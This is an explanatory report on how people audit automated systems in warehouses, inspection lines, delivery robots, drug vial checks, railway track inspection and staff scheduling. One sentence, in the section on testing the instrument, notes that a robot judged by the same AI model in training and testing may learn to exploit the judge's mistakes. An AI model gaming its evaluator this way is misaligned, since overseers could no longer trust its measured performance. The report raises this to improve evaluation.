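If a site checks 500 items a week and usually finds errors in 2% of them, the limits are 0.1% and 3.9%. Twenty errors in a week, or 4%, would set off an alarm, but 15 would not. If the error rate stayed at 2%, chance alone would push a week above the upper limit about once every six years. A week with no errors falls below the lower limit, and the manager should find out whether the machine has improved or the checkers have stopped looking.

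These limits are slow to detect small changes. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the chart raises an alarm after about two weeks on average, but a rise to 3% takes about eight weeks. At 10,000 items a week, the rise to 3% adds roughly 800 errors before the alarm. A cumulative chart, which adds up each week's excess over the usual count, detects small lasting rises sooner.

PIC/S also asks sites to monitor the data going into a model. A chart of image brightness or item weight can reveal a dirty lens or a new supplier before any errors appear, without anyone checking items by hand. False alarms are a bigger problem with this kind of monitoring, because a change in the data may do almost no harm, as happened on one of Lee's supply-chain tasks. An alarm about the inputs therefore justifies enlarging the audit sample, but usually not stopping the machine.

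### Testing the instrument and the labels

Every rate in this section depends on the camera, scale, program or person used to judge whether a result is right. A simple first check is to see what the instrument reports when the machine does nothing. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of its 200 simulated scenes counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had meaningfully acted, so an idle robot would have scored 2.5%. The researchers excluded those scenes and watched the recording of every claimed success. Watching only the successes misses good work that the instrument marked as failed, so a site should review some failures as well.

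The next step is to give the instrument good and bad results that people have already verified. By the same 3/n rule, it must catch every fault in a set of about 60 to show that it misses fewer than 5%. These faults should resemble the ones the machine really makes. *Physical AI* describes an AI model that judged success from videos. On first-person videos, its balanced accuracy (guessing would give 50%) was 99% on the training data and 62% on new data. The survey also advises against using the same AI judge for a robot's training and its final test, because the robot may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

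Human labels can be just as unreliable. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers decided whether patients had suffered an adverse event. On average, they detected an estimated 65% of the real events and reported an event in 18% of the cases without one. The best reviewer detected 93% of the real events and the worst under 6%. Combining opinions helped a great deal, and when at least 14 of the 30 reported an event, the estimated chance that it was real exceeded 99%. These estimates come from a statistical model of the reviewers' ratings, so they could be wrong where nearly all the reviewers made the same mistake.

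Few sites can assign 30 reviewers, but two people can label each test case separately and send disagreements to a third. PIC/S also suggests using validated equipment or laboratory tests to verify labels. Wrong reference labels distort any comparison that relies on them, including a test of a laboratory robot against mislabelled protocols.

Even small labelling errors matter when faults are rare. Suppose 1% of items are bad, and checkers catch 80% of the bad items but wrongly reject 1% of the good ones. They will report an error rate of 0.8% + 0.99%, or 1.79%, and more than half of the "errors" will be good items. If the site knows the checkers' detection rate d and false alarm rate f, it can work back to the true rate:

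true rate = (reported rate − f)/(d − f) = (1.79% − 1%)/(80% − 1%) = 1%.

The answer is very sensitive to f, the share of good items that checkers reject. If the site believed f was 1.5% instead of 1%, it would estimate a true error rate of only 0.4% from the same report. Having a second person re-examine every item the first one rejected, about 36 in a sample of 2,000, is safer. This removes most of the false alarms, and planted faults show how many bad items the first checker missed.

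## Moving and storing goods

Most sites can check only a sample of finished work, but Amazon had people check each of 100,000 attempts by its shelf-storage robot. Hudson and colleagues report what the robot gets wrong and which errors its own sensors miss. The job is hard to automate because one warehouse can hold more than a million different products, and the robot often has only their approximate sizes and weights.

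### A thin box and a bin full of clothes

The most promising bin for a thin box may already be full of bagged clothes. Elastic bands partly hide the clothes, so Amazon used pictures of bins with and without the bands to train the software that estimates the available room.

The software then adds up the widths of the items it detects and subtracts the total from the width of the bin. This treats the clothes as solid, and estimates of free space from images alone were 3.6 cm too low on average. Once the robot has stored something in a bin, it also uses touch measurements of how far the contents compress, and the average error for the next item falls to almost zero. Individual estimates are still often wrong by 3 cm or more, so the robot sometimes has to try storing an item to find out whether it fits.

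The planner gives priority to movements that usually succeed. It starts with items that fit an existing gap, and matches the largest item to the smallest gap that will hold it. It moves on to bins where the robot has to make room only after these options run out. To fit the box, the robot slides its aluminium plank between the clothes and the wall of the bin and sweeps the clothes sideways. If the box still does not fit, it goes back to the buffer until a better bin is available.

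A newer planner that learns from past attempts raised the average from 308 to 326 items an hour (6%) in a comparison on one robot cell. But Amazon has to collect new training data whenever engineers change how the robot moves.

### What people found in 100,000 attempts

| Outcome | All attempts | Item placed in free space | Contents swept aside first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 85.86% | 90.72% | 66.67% |
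| Unproductive, with the item kept for another try | 9.31% | 5.68% | 23.66% |
| Defect | 4.83% | 3.60% | 9.68% |
| Average time for a success | not given | 10.9 s | 13.7 s |

The defects include drops (3.77% of attempts), damage (0.24%) and other problems, such as an item sticking out of its bin (0.82%).

An unproductive attempt wastes only time. Each one takes 18 to 20 seconds, so these attempts made up 9% of all attempts but about 15% of the time the robot spent on them. Hudson and colleagues want to reduce them to about 3% rather than zero, because a robot that never took a risk would leave usable space empty and send more bookcases away half full.

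Sweeping accounted for a fifth of the attempts and 40% of the defects. Banning it would lower the defect rate only to 3.6%, and the robot could no longer use many of the fuller bins.

A better candidate is the rule for elastic bands. In 4.8% of attempts the hook did not clear the bands completely, and the robot continued because 60% of these attempts still succeed. These attempts also caused 19% of all drops, sometimes because a band flung the item back out. Per 100,000 attempts overall, continuing produces about 2,900 good placements and 700 drops. If the robot stopped whenever a band was in the way, it would have to redo about four placements that would have succeeded for each drop it avoided, which would take less than a minute of robot time. A person could easily take longer to fetch an item from the floor and check it for damage. Hudson and colleagues also conclude that the rule has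 to change as the system grows.

Damage is rare but expensive, and different causes need different fixes. More than a quarter of it came from items hitting the floor, so reducing drops would also reduce damage. Another 14% was damage to books, whose pages can catch on a neighbouring item and fold back. The gripper caused a further 10% by crushing light boxes, because it squeezed everything with the same force. Amazon could probably prevent this by adjusting the force to the item's weight.

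### Why the robot does not notice a drop

The robot detects that it has released an item partly from the width of its jaws, but the jaws close the same way whether the item lands in the bin or on the floor.

The checks during insertion work best on firm items of reasonable thickness, which is why they missed the bagged soft toy. With items 2 mm thick or less, the jaws flex too much to show reliably whether the item has left them. A band can also throw an item out after the gripper has let go. Sometimes the item that drops was already in the bin, and the gripper's width reading can't detect that.

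Amazon's item-tracking software automatically labels drops, so they do not stay hidden for long, but it does not label damage or items that stick out. Damage and protruding items made up 1,063 of the 4,830 defects (22%), and many would probably have gone unnoticed if nobody had looked. A routine audit of this robot should therefore concentrate on the condition of the items in the bins.

Hudson and colleagues suggest using cameras during the insertion as well as before it. A camera could have shown the toy bending the wrong way in time for the robot to pull it back.

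### The comparison with human workers

In March 2025 the robots stored an average of 224 items an hour, 8% fewer than the 243 stored by people working on the same floor. The robots were also below Amazon's target of 300. People stored small items quickly but were slower with large items and with bins that required crouching or a stepladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that people's rate would rise by 4.5% if robots filled only the top rows.

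The comparison covers speed but leaves out errors and the people who support the robots. One worker feeds three robots, which together store 672 items an hour. At the defect rate in the study, they would produce about 38 defects an hour, including 29 drops. If each defect takes a minute to correct, feeding the robots and correcting their defects requires about 1.6 people. That works out to roughly 410 items per hour of human work, well above the 243 a person stores. The advantage disappears if each defect takes about 2.8 minutes to correct, even before counting the cost of the robots, their maintenance or the jams that people clear. The time spent on defects is therefore at least as important as the 8% difference in speed.

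### Picking packages and loose items

In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) tested software meant to improve how a robot arm with eight suction cups lifts packages from a conveyor before passing each one to a mobile robot. The software takes a proposed pick and adjusts the position, the angle and the choice of cups to raise the predicted chance of success.

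The baseline generated picks with hand-written rules and ranked them with a model trained on earlier picks. This system was already good, so the experiment measured what the adjustment added to it. Each version made a million picks in Amazon's test cells.

| Result | Baseline | With adjusted picks |
|---|---|---|
| Missed picks | 2.23% | 1.80% |
| Several packages lifted at once | 0.84% | 0.89% |
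| No possible pick found | 4.49% | 4.48% |

The published margins of error are implausibly narrow. Even with a million independent picks, the missed-pick rate would be uncertain by about ±0.03 percentage points. The 0.43-point improvement is far larger, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The small rise in multiple picks also looks real, and Li and colleagues suggest that a better grip makes it easier to lift a second package by accident.

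Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each error. If a missed pick leaves the package on the belt, another try takes a few seconds. If the package falls beside the belt, a person has to intervene, and the package may be damaged, lost or blocking the machine. A double pick can put two packages on a mobile robot meant for one, and the error may go unnoticed until a package reaches the wrong destination.

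Suppose retrying a pick costs $0.05, dropping a package on the floor costs $2, and one missed pick in ten ends with a package on the floor. The average missed pick then costs about $0.25, and avoiding 4,300 of them per million saves roughly $1,050. The 500 extra double picks outweigh that saving if each costs more than about $2.10. At $5 each, the site would lose about $1,450 per million picks by adopting the software, even though it misses 19% fewer packages.

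Loose items are harder for robots to pick than packages because they vary more and break more easily. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict from colour images, depth and item outlines whether a proposed pick would work. Their baseline, a much simpler model based on expert-chosen features, beat several ready-made image models. The new model overtook the baseline only after training on images from Amazon's own robots.

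About 11 picks succeeded in these data for every one that failed, so a model could be right about 92% of the time by always predicting success. Wang and colleagues countered this by giving failures more weight in training. Most of the examples were also picks that an earlier system had judged promising, so a smaller set of random picks was useful for testing the model on partly hidden items.

Damage needs a separate measure, because an item can reach its destination and still be harmed. Wang and colleagues mention that a bad pick can damage glasses and books, and that boxes can come open.

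### Getting help from a remote operator

When a picking robot cannot determine what to do, it can request help from a remote operator. The operator typically sees a camera image of the pile, sometimes with the software's estimated outline of each item. The operator can then point to a place in the image or drive the robot directly.

An operator can direct a robot by clicking on an item or on a place to grasp it. The robot then plans and makes the movement itself, much as in the bin-picking system that Kaipa and colleagues developed with NIST. A short connection delay does little harm as long as nothing in the pile has moved. The click can also be used as a training example for the robot.

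A remote operator who drives a machine steers it using live video, so a delay or a frozen picture can cause a collision. Driving makes more sense when the machine is physically stuck and a single click would not free it. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, describes pavement robots that remote operators can take over and drive in this way.

Plus One Robotics claims a figure of five to six seconds per failed pick. That is plausible if a person only has to point, but hardly anyone could steer a robot arm through a whole pick so quickly. A buyer should ask whether the figure includes the time a call waits for an answer, and how often the robot's next attempt succeeds.

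The site also has to decide what the robot does if nobody answers. A stock ticket that Eluna refers to a person can wait in a list, but an arm holding a package over a conveyor may block everything behind it. The safest default is usually to put the item aside after a fixed time and carry on with others, which Amazon's storage robot can do because it has a buffer. Avraham's patent instead lets the robot act with less confidence when all its helpers are busy, which is riskier.

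Adding staff does not help if the robot does not request assistance. Rojas mentions a Los Angeles delivery robot that repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Serve Robotics, which operates the robot, said that nobody was controlling it remotely and that a safety system meant to predict pedestrians' movements and give way had instead made it obstruct him.

### How many robots one operator can help

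Suppose each robot makes 224 attempts an hour, 1% of attempts need help, and a call takes 30 seconds on average. Thirty robots make about 67 calls an hour, which take 2,016 seconds, so the operator is busy 56% of the time. If ρ is the busy share and s is the average length of a call, then

average wait = s × ρ/(1 − ρ).

For 30 robots, this is 30 × 0.56/0.44, or about 38 seconds.

| | 30 robots | 45 robots |
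|---|---|---|
| Calls an hour | 67 | 101 |
| Operator busy | 56% | 84% |
| Average wait before help begins | 38 s | 158 s |
| Calls that wait more than five minutes | 0.7% | 17% |
| Share of attempts needing help at which the operator can no longer keep up | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Increasing the number of robots from 30 to 45 makes the average wait four times as long, because the queue shrinks only when the operator has spare time, which falls from 44% to 16%. With 45 robots, a batch of slippery bags that raised the share of attempts needing help from 1% to 1.2% would make the queue grow until somebody intervened.

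The formula assumes that calls arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with most calls short and a few long. It also assumes that one operator takes them in order without breaks and that no robot cancels its call. Waits would be half as long if every call took exactly 30 seconds, and longer if several robots tended to meet the same difficult products at the same time.

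Another assumption is that robots set the difficult item aside and keep working, so calls keep arriving at the same rate. If each robot instead stops until it gets help, it makes no new calls while it waits, and the average wait with 45 robots falls to about 82 seconds. But nearly three of the 45 robots are then idle at any moment. A second operator would cut that to about one and recover around 440 attempts an hour, which would probably justify the extra wage.

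Sharing operators also shortens waits. When two operators each handle their own 45 robots, calls wait 158 seconds on average, but when both answer calls from all 90 robots, the average falls to 72 seconds. This is one advantage of a remote service, provided its customers' busy periods do not coincide.

Small errors in the inputs matter a lot when an operator is this busy. Amazon's figure of 224 an hour counts items stored, but the example treats it as the number of attempts. At the study's success rate, storing 224 items takes about 261 attempts. If 1% of those attempts needed help, an operator with 45 robots would be busy 98% of the time, and the average wait would exceed 20 minutes.

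### Seoul's delivery robots and the 99.2% figure

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery service Baemin, announced on 2 December 2026 that its robots in Seoul cover 99.2% of their travel distance without human intervention. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure in its headline as a share of journeys, which is a very different claim. *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) also attributes the figure to the company, and none of the news reports cites a study supporting it.

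On a 2 km delivery trip, people would be involved for an average of 16 m, about the width of a large road. If every robot needed help at one such crossing, no delivery would be free of human help. If people instead drove one robot in 125 for its whole trip and never helped the others, 99.2% of deliveries would be free of human help. The distance figure fits both cases. Rojas's headline states that staff steer the robots through every crosswalk, but Lee's article, which Rojas cites for the Seoul figures, does not support that either.

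A distance-based rate also leaves out the time a robot spends standing still, such as ten minutes stuck at a kerb. 변 (2026) reports in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* that 20 robots operate for 14 hours a day and together cover 7,000 km a month. That is less than 1 km per robot per hour, so they must spend much of the day stationary, presumably waiting for orders, traffic lights or sometimes help. An operator's log may also omit help from passers-by. Rojas cites research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a delivery robot that had got stuck.

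The company's other figures are more informative about labour. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, but Lee gives no absolute number, so the current rate could be one per delivery or one in every ten deliveries. One operator used to watch two or three robots. 변 reports that this had risen to more than ten by April and is now more than 20. Serve Robotics says that new software cut its interventions by a third, but Rojas also gives no starting level.

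Part of the Seoul improvement comes from changing the operator's job. Woowa Brothers' operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. This depends on the robots detecting their own problems. To show how well it works, the company would need to publish the share of deliveries completed without help, the operator time per delivery, and the number of incidents in which a robot needed help but did not request it. It presumably has some of this data already, since it calculated that interventions per delivery had fallen to an eighth of their earlier level.

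## Inspecting products and infrastructure

A cracked part that an inspection machine has passed looks like the good ones, so people still check much of the machines' work. People also miss defects, and how many get through depends a great deal on which items they check and whether they can see the machine's result.

### How a camera system scores an item

A camera photographs each item under fixed lighting, and software aligns the picture so that every item appears in the same position. A neural network then turns the picture into a score. Engineers can train the network to tell good items from bad ones if they have enough pictures of defects, but defects are often too rare, so many systems learn from good items only. The software divides each new picture into small patches and measures how much each patch differs from the most similar patches in pictures of good items. It uses the largest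 difference as the item's score, because an average would hide a scratch that covered only three of 1,000 patches.

The system flags an item if the score passes a threshold, and it can show a reviewer which patches raised the score. Using the largest difference makes false alarms more likely, because a single speck of dust can trigger one. If each of 1,000 patches has a 1 in 50,000 chance of passing the threshold for a harmless reason, the system will flag about 2% of good items. The score measures difference rather than the chance of a defect, so a site has to calibrate it on known items before using it in the referral formula.

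### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a factory inspects 10,000 items, of which 50 are defective. The machine flags 95% of the defective items and 2% of the good ones. On average, it flags about 247 items, of which about 48 are defective, and misses 2.5 defective items.

Having people review only the flagged items takes the least time, about two hours at 30 seconds each. If they dismiss 10% of the correct flags, 4.75 defective items are returned to the good ones, nearly twice as many as the machine missed. Reviewers would have to dismiss less than 5.3% of the correct flags to miss fewer defects than the machine.

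The review can still be useful because it saves up to 199 good items that the factory would otherwise throw away. Ignoring labour costs, it is worthwhile if letting one more defect through costs less than throwing away about 42 good items, which is probably true for biscuits but not for syringes.

People can also review every item with the machine's marks on the screen. Suppose they again dismiss 10% of the real flags and, because they have come to trust unmarked pictures, notice only 40% of the defects the machine missed. They would find one more defect than people who review only the flags, and spend 81 more hours.

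Alternatively, a person and the machine can judge every item independently, and a second person can settle their disagreements. Without the machine's marks, the inspector might catch 80% of the defects and wrongly reject 1% of the good items. If the inspector's misses are unrelated to the machine's, both miss only 0.5 of the 50 defects on average. They disagree on about 306 items, of which 11.5 are defective. If the second person dismisses 10% of those defects, another 1.15 get through.

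| Arrangement | Items reviewed by people | Hours of work | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, with every flagged item thrown away | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| People review only the flags | 247 | 2 | 7.25 |
| People review everything with the machine's marks | 10,000 | 83 | 6.25 |
| Person and machine judge independently | 10,000, plus 306 again | 86 | 1.65 |

Independent judgement lets the fewest defects through, but it takes about 15 more hours than reviewing flags for each additional defect found. The 1.65 figure is also optimistic, because a hairline crack that barely shows in the picture is hard for both the person and the machine to detect. It helps if the person examines the item itself.

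In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, with the software's marks available to them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 randomly assigned women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. The trial tested the marks and the extra attention to risky cases together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

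### Why checkers miss defects

Attention tends to fall during a long, dull monitoring task. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They noticed about 85% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 75% after that.

The effect may be smaller in real inspection. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2016) reports a trial with nearly 1.2 million women in England. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the second reader went through the batch in a different order from the first, and in 0.87% when both used the same order. A different order should have helped, because two readers who use the same order may both be tired when they reach the same women. The readers worked at their own pace, unlike Mackworth's volunteers.

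There is stronger evidence that people miss more defects when defects are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists. The researchers added 50 known cancer cases to ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. In a session where half the cases were cancers, radiologists missed 12%.

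In the factory example, defects make up 0.5% of all items but 19% of flagged items, so their rarity should affect people less when they review only flagged items. Only about one in 3,900 of the items the machine passes is defective. Someone checking those at 30 seconds each would encounter a defect about once every 33 hours, and might well miss it. A random audit of passed items can measure the machine's error rate but is a poor way to catch defects.

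People also defer to the machine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

Excessive deference to a machine may get worse as the machine becomes more accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their CVs. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI system that was about 75%, about 85% or almost always correct, and told those using AI how accurate it was. The comparison uses the last 32 CVs, after a practice period, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed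 an attention check.

| Result | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time per CV | 20.2 s in total | +8.8 s | −1.5 s |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | +3.4 points | +2.3 points |
| Accuracy on a 10-point scale that includes confidence | 7.08 | +0.31 | +0.10 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly spent more time on each CV, but it is doubtful whether they also made better decisions. The difference between the two AI groups was borderline on the 10-point scale (p = 0.05), and the difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51).

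Recruiters also lost accuracy by rejecting good advice, though Dell'Acqua emphasises those who stopped thinking for themselves. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right about 75% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting every recommendation. Those with the almost perfect AI were right only about 85% of the time. The factory's reviewers miss defects in a similar way, by dismissing real flags.

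The finding about time probably transfers to inspection better than the finding about accuracy. A CV gives only indirect evidence of mathematical ability, while a crack is often visible to anyone who looks carefully. The recruiters also worked for about an hour with systems that were often wrong, whereas inspectors may work for months with a machine that is right 98% of the time, which gives them more reason to stop looking. The experiment does not justify buying a less accurate machine, because the 85% accurate AI on its own would have made fewer mistakes than either group of recruiters.

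### Planted defects, second checks and rotation

Planted defects give only a rough measure of how many real defects reviewers miss. If reviewers dismiss 10 of 100 planted flags, their true dismissal rate is probably between 5% and 18%. To measure how much reviewers defer to the system's marks, some planted defects should appear without a mark, and some good items should carry a false mark. Staff also need a reliable way to find and remove the planted items, such as a label that shows only under ultraviolet light.

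Planting defects can also make them less rare, but raising their share from 0.5% to 10% of the items people see would require about 1,056 planted defects and nearly nine more hours of work. If inspectors behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, their miss rate might fall from about 30% to 16%, which would mean finding about seven more of the 50 real defects.

Practice may achieve much of this with fewer resources. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that several remedies failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep to a better standard when targets became rare again.

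A blind second check is worthwhile when people review only flagged items. Suppose the factory rejects a flagged item unless two people dismiss it. If their mistakes are independent, the number of defects wrongly dismissed falls from 4.75 to about 0.5. If half of the defects one reviewer dismisses would fool any reviewer, the number falls only to 2.6, about as many as the machine misses.

The second reviewer should see all 247 flags without knowing the first reviewer's verdicts. Sending only the 204 items the first reviewer dismissed would save about 20 minutes, but defects would again be rare, at 2.3% of the items. The second reviewer would also soon learn that someone had already cleared every item.

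Rotation is easy to introduce. European aviation rules, for example, normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. Rotation probably helps when a conveyor sets the pace. Based on the English screening trial, it may help less where people already control their own pace. A rested inspector also still has to find rare defects and may be swayed by the machine's output.

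### How drug makers compare machines with inspectors

Makers of injectable drugs check every vial or syringe for cracks, particles and other visible defects. Before a machine can take over this work, they commonly use a method that Knapp and Kushner published in 1980 to show that it performs at least as well as people. Inspectors often disagree about a tiny particle, so the Knapp procedure treats each container's detectability as a probability:

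1. Staff assemble a test set, say 250 containers ranging from perfect to obviously defective.
2. Several inspectors examine every container repeatedly without knowing the earlier verdicts. Five inspectors who each examine the set ten times provide 50 verdicts per container.
3. Staff calculate how often the inspectors rejected each container. Those rejected at least 70% of the time form the reject zone, those rejected less than 30% of the time form the accept zone, and the rest are in a grey zone.
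4. The machine inspects the same set several times. It passes if its average rejection rate in the reject zone is at least as high as the inspectors' rate. Staff also check that it does not reject too many containers from the accept zone.

At ten seconds each, the 12,500 human inspections take about 35 hours. The test set contains far more defects than a normal batch, and the inspectors know it is a test, so they probably perform better than in production. This makes the standard harder for the machine to meet.

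A machine can pass on its average rejection rate and still miss most containers with a serious defect. Suppose the reject zone contains 40 containers and the inspectors reject them 86% of the time. A machine that always rejects 36 of them, but rejects the four with glass splinters only 10% of the time, averages 91% and passes. A manufacturer should therefore also compare results for each kind of defect. The inspectors' decisions also set the standard, so if a machine finds a real particle that most inspectors overlook, the test may count a false rejection.

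The Knapp approach suits Annex 22, the draft guidance on AI in medicines manufacturing, because the draft would require a model to match the process it replaces. In critical uses that directly affect patients, product quality or data, PIC/S would allow only static models, which do not keep learning during use. An inspection network could therefore qualify only if engineers freeze it after training and testing, rather than letting it adjust itself after every rejected vial.

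The PIC/S draft would also bar large language models and other generative AI from critical uses. The European Medicines Agency is reassessing this, and scheduled a workshop on the guidance for 30 June and 1 July 2026. GMP Publishing reports that many commenters wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of bans on particular technologies. The guidance was still not final in August, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), and existing law and guidance apply until it is.

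### The dispute over railway track inspection

American railways and track workers disagree about how often people should inspect track that machines also measure. Track geometry systems, often mounted on a wagon in an ordinary freight train, measure the distance between the rails, their height and alignment, and other aspects of the track's shape. Federal rules require a person to inspect most busy main lines twice a week. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, which represents the freight railways, asked for permission to reduce these inspections. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), granted part of the request on 5 December 2025.

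| | What the railways requested | What the regulator allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Geometry measurements | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to deal with a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to deal with a serious geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Return to normal inspections if there are too many defects | After two months over the limit | From the next inspection week |

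A geometry defect is serious if trains would have to slow by at least two speed classes for the track to meet the standards. The limits per 100 miles tested are 2 geometry defects and 0.1 serious ones. The permission lasts five years, and the regulator planned to consider further reductions after the first year.

How strict the limits are depends on how a railway groups its track. Union Pacific put about 2,200 miles into ten groups averaging 220 miles. One serious defect in 220 miles is 0.45 per 100 miles, more than four times the limit. BNSF divided about 24,000 miles into two territories. A territory of 12,000 miles could have 12 serious defects and stay within the limit, even if all 12 were on the same short stretch. The track workers' union, BMWED, objects that broad groups can hide local problems.

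A qualified employee also reviews each abnormal reading the machine flags and can dismiss it as an error, for example when the measured gauge jumps at a frog, the piece that lets wheels cross another rail. Staff measure confirmed defects on the track, but the rules do not require anyone to visit the site of a dismissed reading. The 24 hours start only when the review is complete, although the regulator tells railways not to delay the review. A random check of dismissed readings would show how many real defects the reviewers dismiss.

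The railways base their case on earlier tests. *AAR seeks FRA permission to scale back visual track inspections* (Stephens, 2025) reports their claim that the defect ratio on the test track fell from 3.08 to 0.24. In BNSF's programme, the automated systems found 200 geometry defects for every one that inspectors found by eye. These results support more frequent measurement, but they are weaker evidence for fewer visual inspections because, as the Federal Railroad Administration notes, several railways never went below the required number during their tests.

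Figures from the union, BMWED, seem to show the opposite. Its *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) counts about 3,573 defects found by people and 454 found by machines in the first month under the new rules, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The union's web page gives first-month totals of 3,170 and 247 for the same two railways, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Separating the defects by type resolves most of the contradiction. In records that BNSF submitted for its notice to the regulator, inspectors had found 7,142 defects, by the union's count, but only 156 concerned geometry. Nearly 98% of their findings were problems that a geometry system does not measure, such as broken fasteners or damaged ties. The machines had found 719 defects, and therefore far more geometry defects than the inspectors. The inspectors found more of the serious geometry defects, at least 42 compared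 with 10, perhaps partly because they saw the track more often. Even the Association of American Railroads' *ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) accepts that people are better at checking frogs, turnouts and vegetation.

These counts don't show how many defects both methods missed. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) comes closer, because researchers compared both methods with verified track conditions. In each of two field tests, four participants inspected by eye from a vehicle on the rails and four used a geometry system. Overall, neither method was better at telling deteriorated track from sound track. Inspectors did better on the broad range of track that needed maintenance, and the geometry system did better on dangerous geometry. Both missed many defects because they tended to report no defect,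 partly, according to the study, because defects were rare. The groups were small and the equipment is now old, but the result suggests the two methods work best together.

The cost of fewer visual inspections is that some defects stay on the track longer. If inspections are T days apart and each has an independent chance q of catching a defect, the average time before somebody finds it is

T × (1/q − ½).

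If an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing a loose fastener, the average time to find it is about 5 days with two inspections a week and 10.5 days with one. A geometry system does not shorten this time. For a slight change in gauge that an inspector notices only 5% of the time, two visual inspections a week take 68 days on average to find it, while a monthly measurement that catches 90% of such changes takes 18. Measuring the track more often therefore helps with geometry whether or not the railways reduce visual inspections. The union wants more frequent measurement with no reduction in visual inspections. Its safety director also argues in The Gazette that inspectors who see the same track twice a week notice subtle changes, which would mean that an inspector's chance of noticing a defect falls as the time between inspections increases.

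There is little evidence yet about accidents. BMWED reports three derailments on Union Pacific's track in just over a month under the new rules, but gives no causes and no earlier rate to compare. Two trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, after Norfolk Southern's permission took effect there on 2 August 2026. The railway told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region, so those derailments cannot show what a reduction would do. A useful comparison would need similar stretches of track with one and two visual inspections a week, the same monthly measurements, and a cause for every derailment.

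## Scheduling and work allocation

A bad schedule is harder to recognise than a cracked part or a box on the floor. It can follow every rule and still send people to the wrong place because the software used outdated figures or optimised for the wrong goal. Software can check the rules, but someone who knows what is happening that day has to judge whether the figures and the goal are right.

### A small staffing problem

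Scheduling software solves an optimization problem. The decision variables are the values the software can set, the hard constraints are rules that no schedule may break, and the objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize.

Suppose ten people work an evening shift in a warehouse. The decision variables are the number of pickers, x, and the number of packers, y. The constraints are that x + y = 10, that x is at most 5 because only five people may drive the picking trucks, and that y is at most 8 because there are eight packing stations. A picker collects the contents of 60 packages an hour, and a packer packs 40. Every package must be picked and packed, so hourly output is the smaller of 60x and 40y. The objective is to maximise this output.

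| Pickers | Packers | Feasible? | Planned output per hour | Output if packers manage only 24 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | No, too few trained drivers | | |
| 5 | 5 | Yes | 200 | 120 |
| 4 | 6 | Yes | **240** | 144 |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | 180 | **168** |
| 2 | 8 | Yes | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 9 | No, too few stations | | |

If 30 people can each work one of three shifts, a single day has about 200 trillion possible rosters, so finding a good one takes software. Checking whether one roster breaks a rule is much easier, and a manager has little reason to spend time on it.

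The software picks four pickers and six packers. Suppose the shift manager knows that tonight's orders are mostly glassware, which takes longer to wrap, so each packer will finish only 24 an hour. The software's plan is still feasible, but moving one person from picking to packing would raise output from 144 to 168 packages an hour. The software calculated correctly but used a packing rate that was too high for these orders.

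The objective can also be wrong for the day. If urgent orders have to leave on an eight o'clock lorry, loading them in time matters more than total output. A manager who reviews a schedule should therefore check that the staff, workloads and working speeds are right for that day, that no rule is missing, and that the objective still fits the site's priorities.

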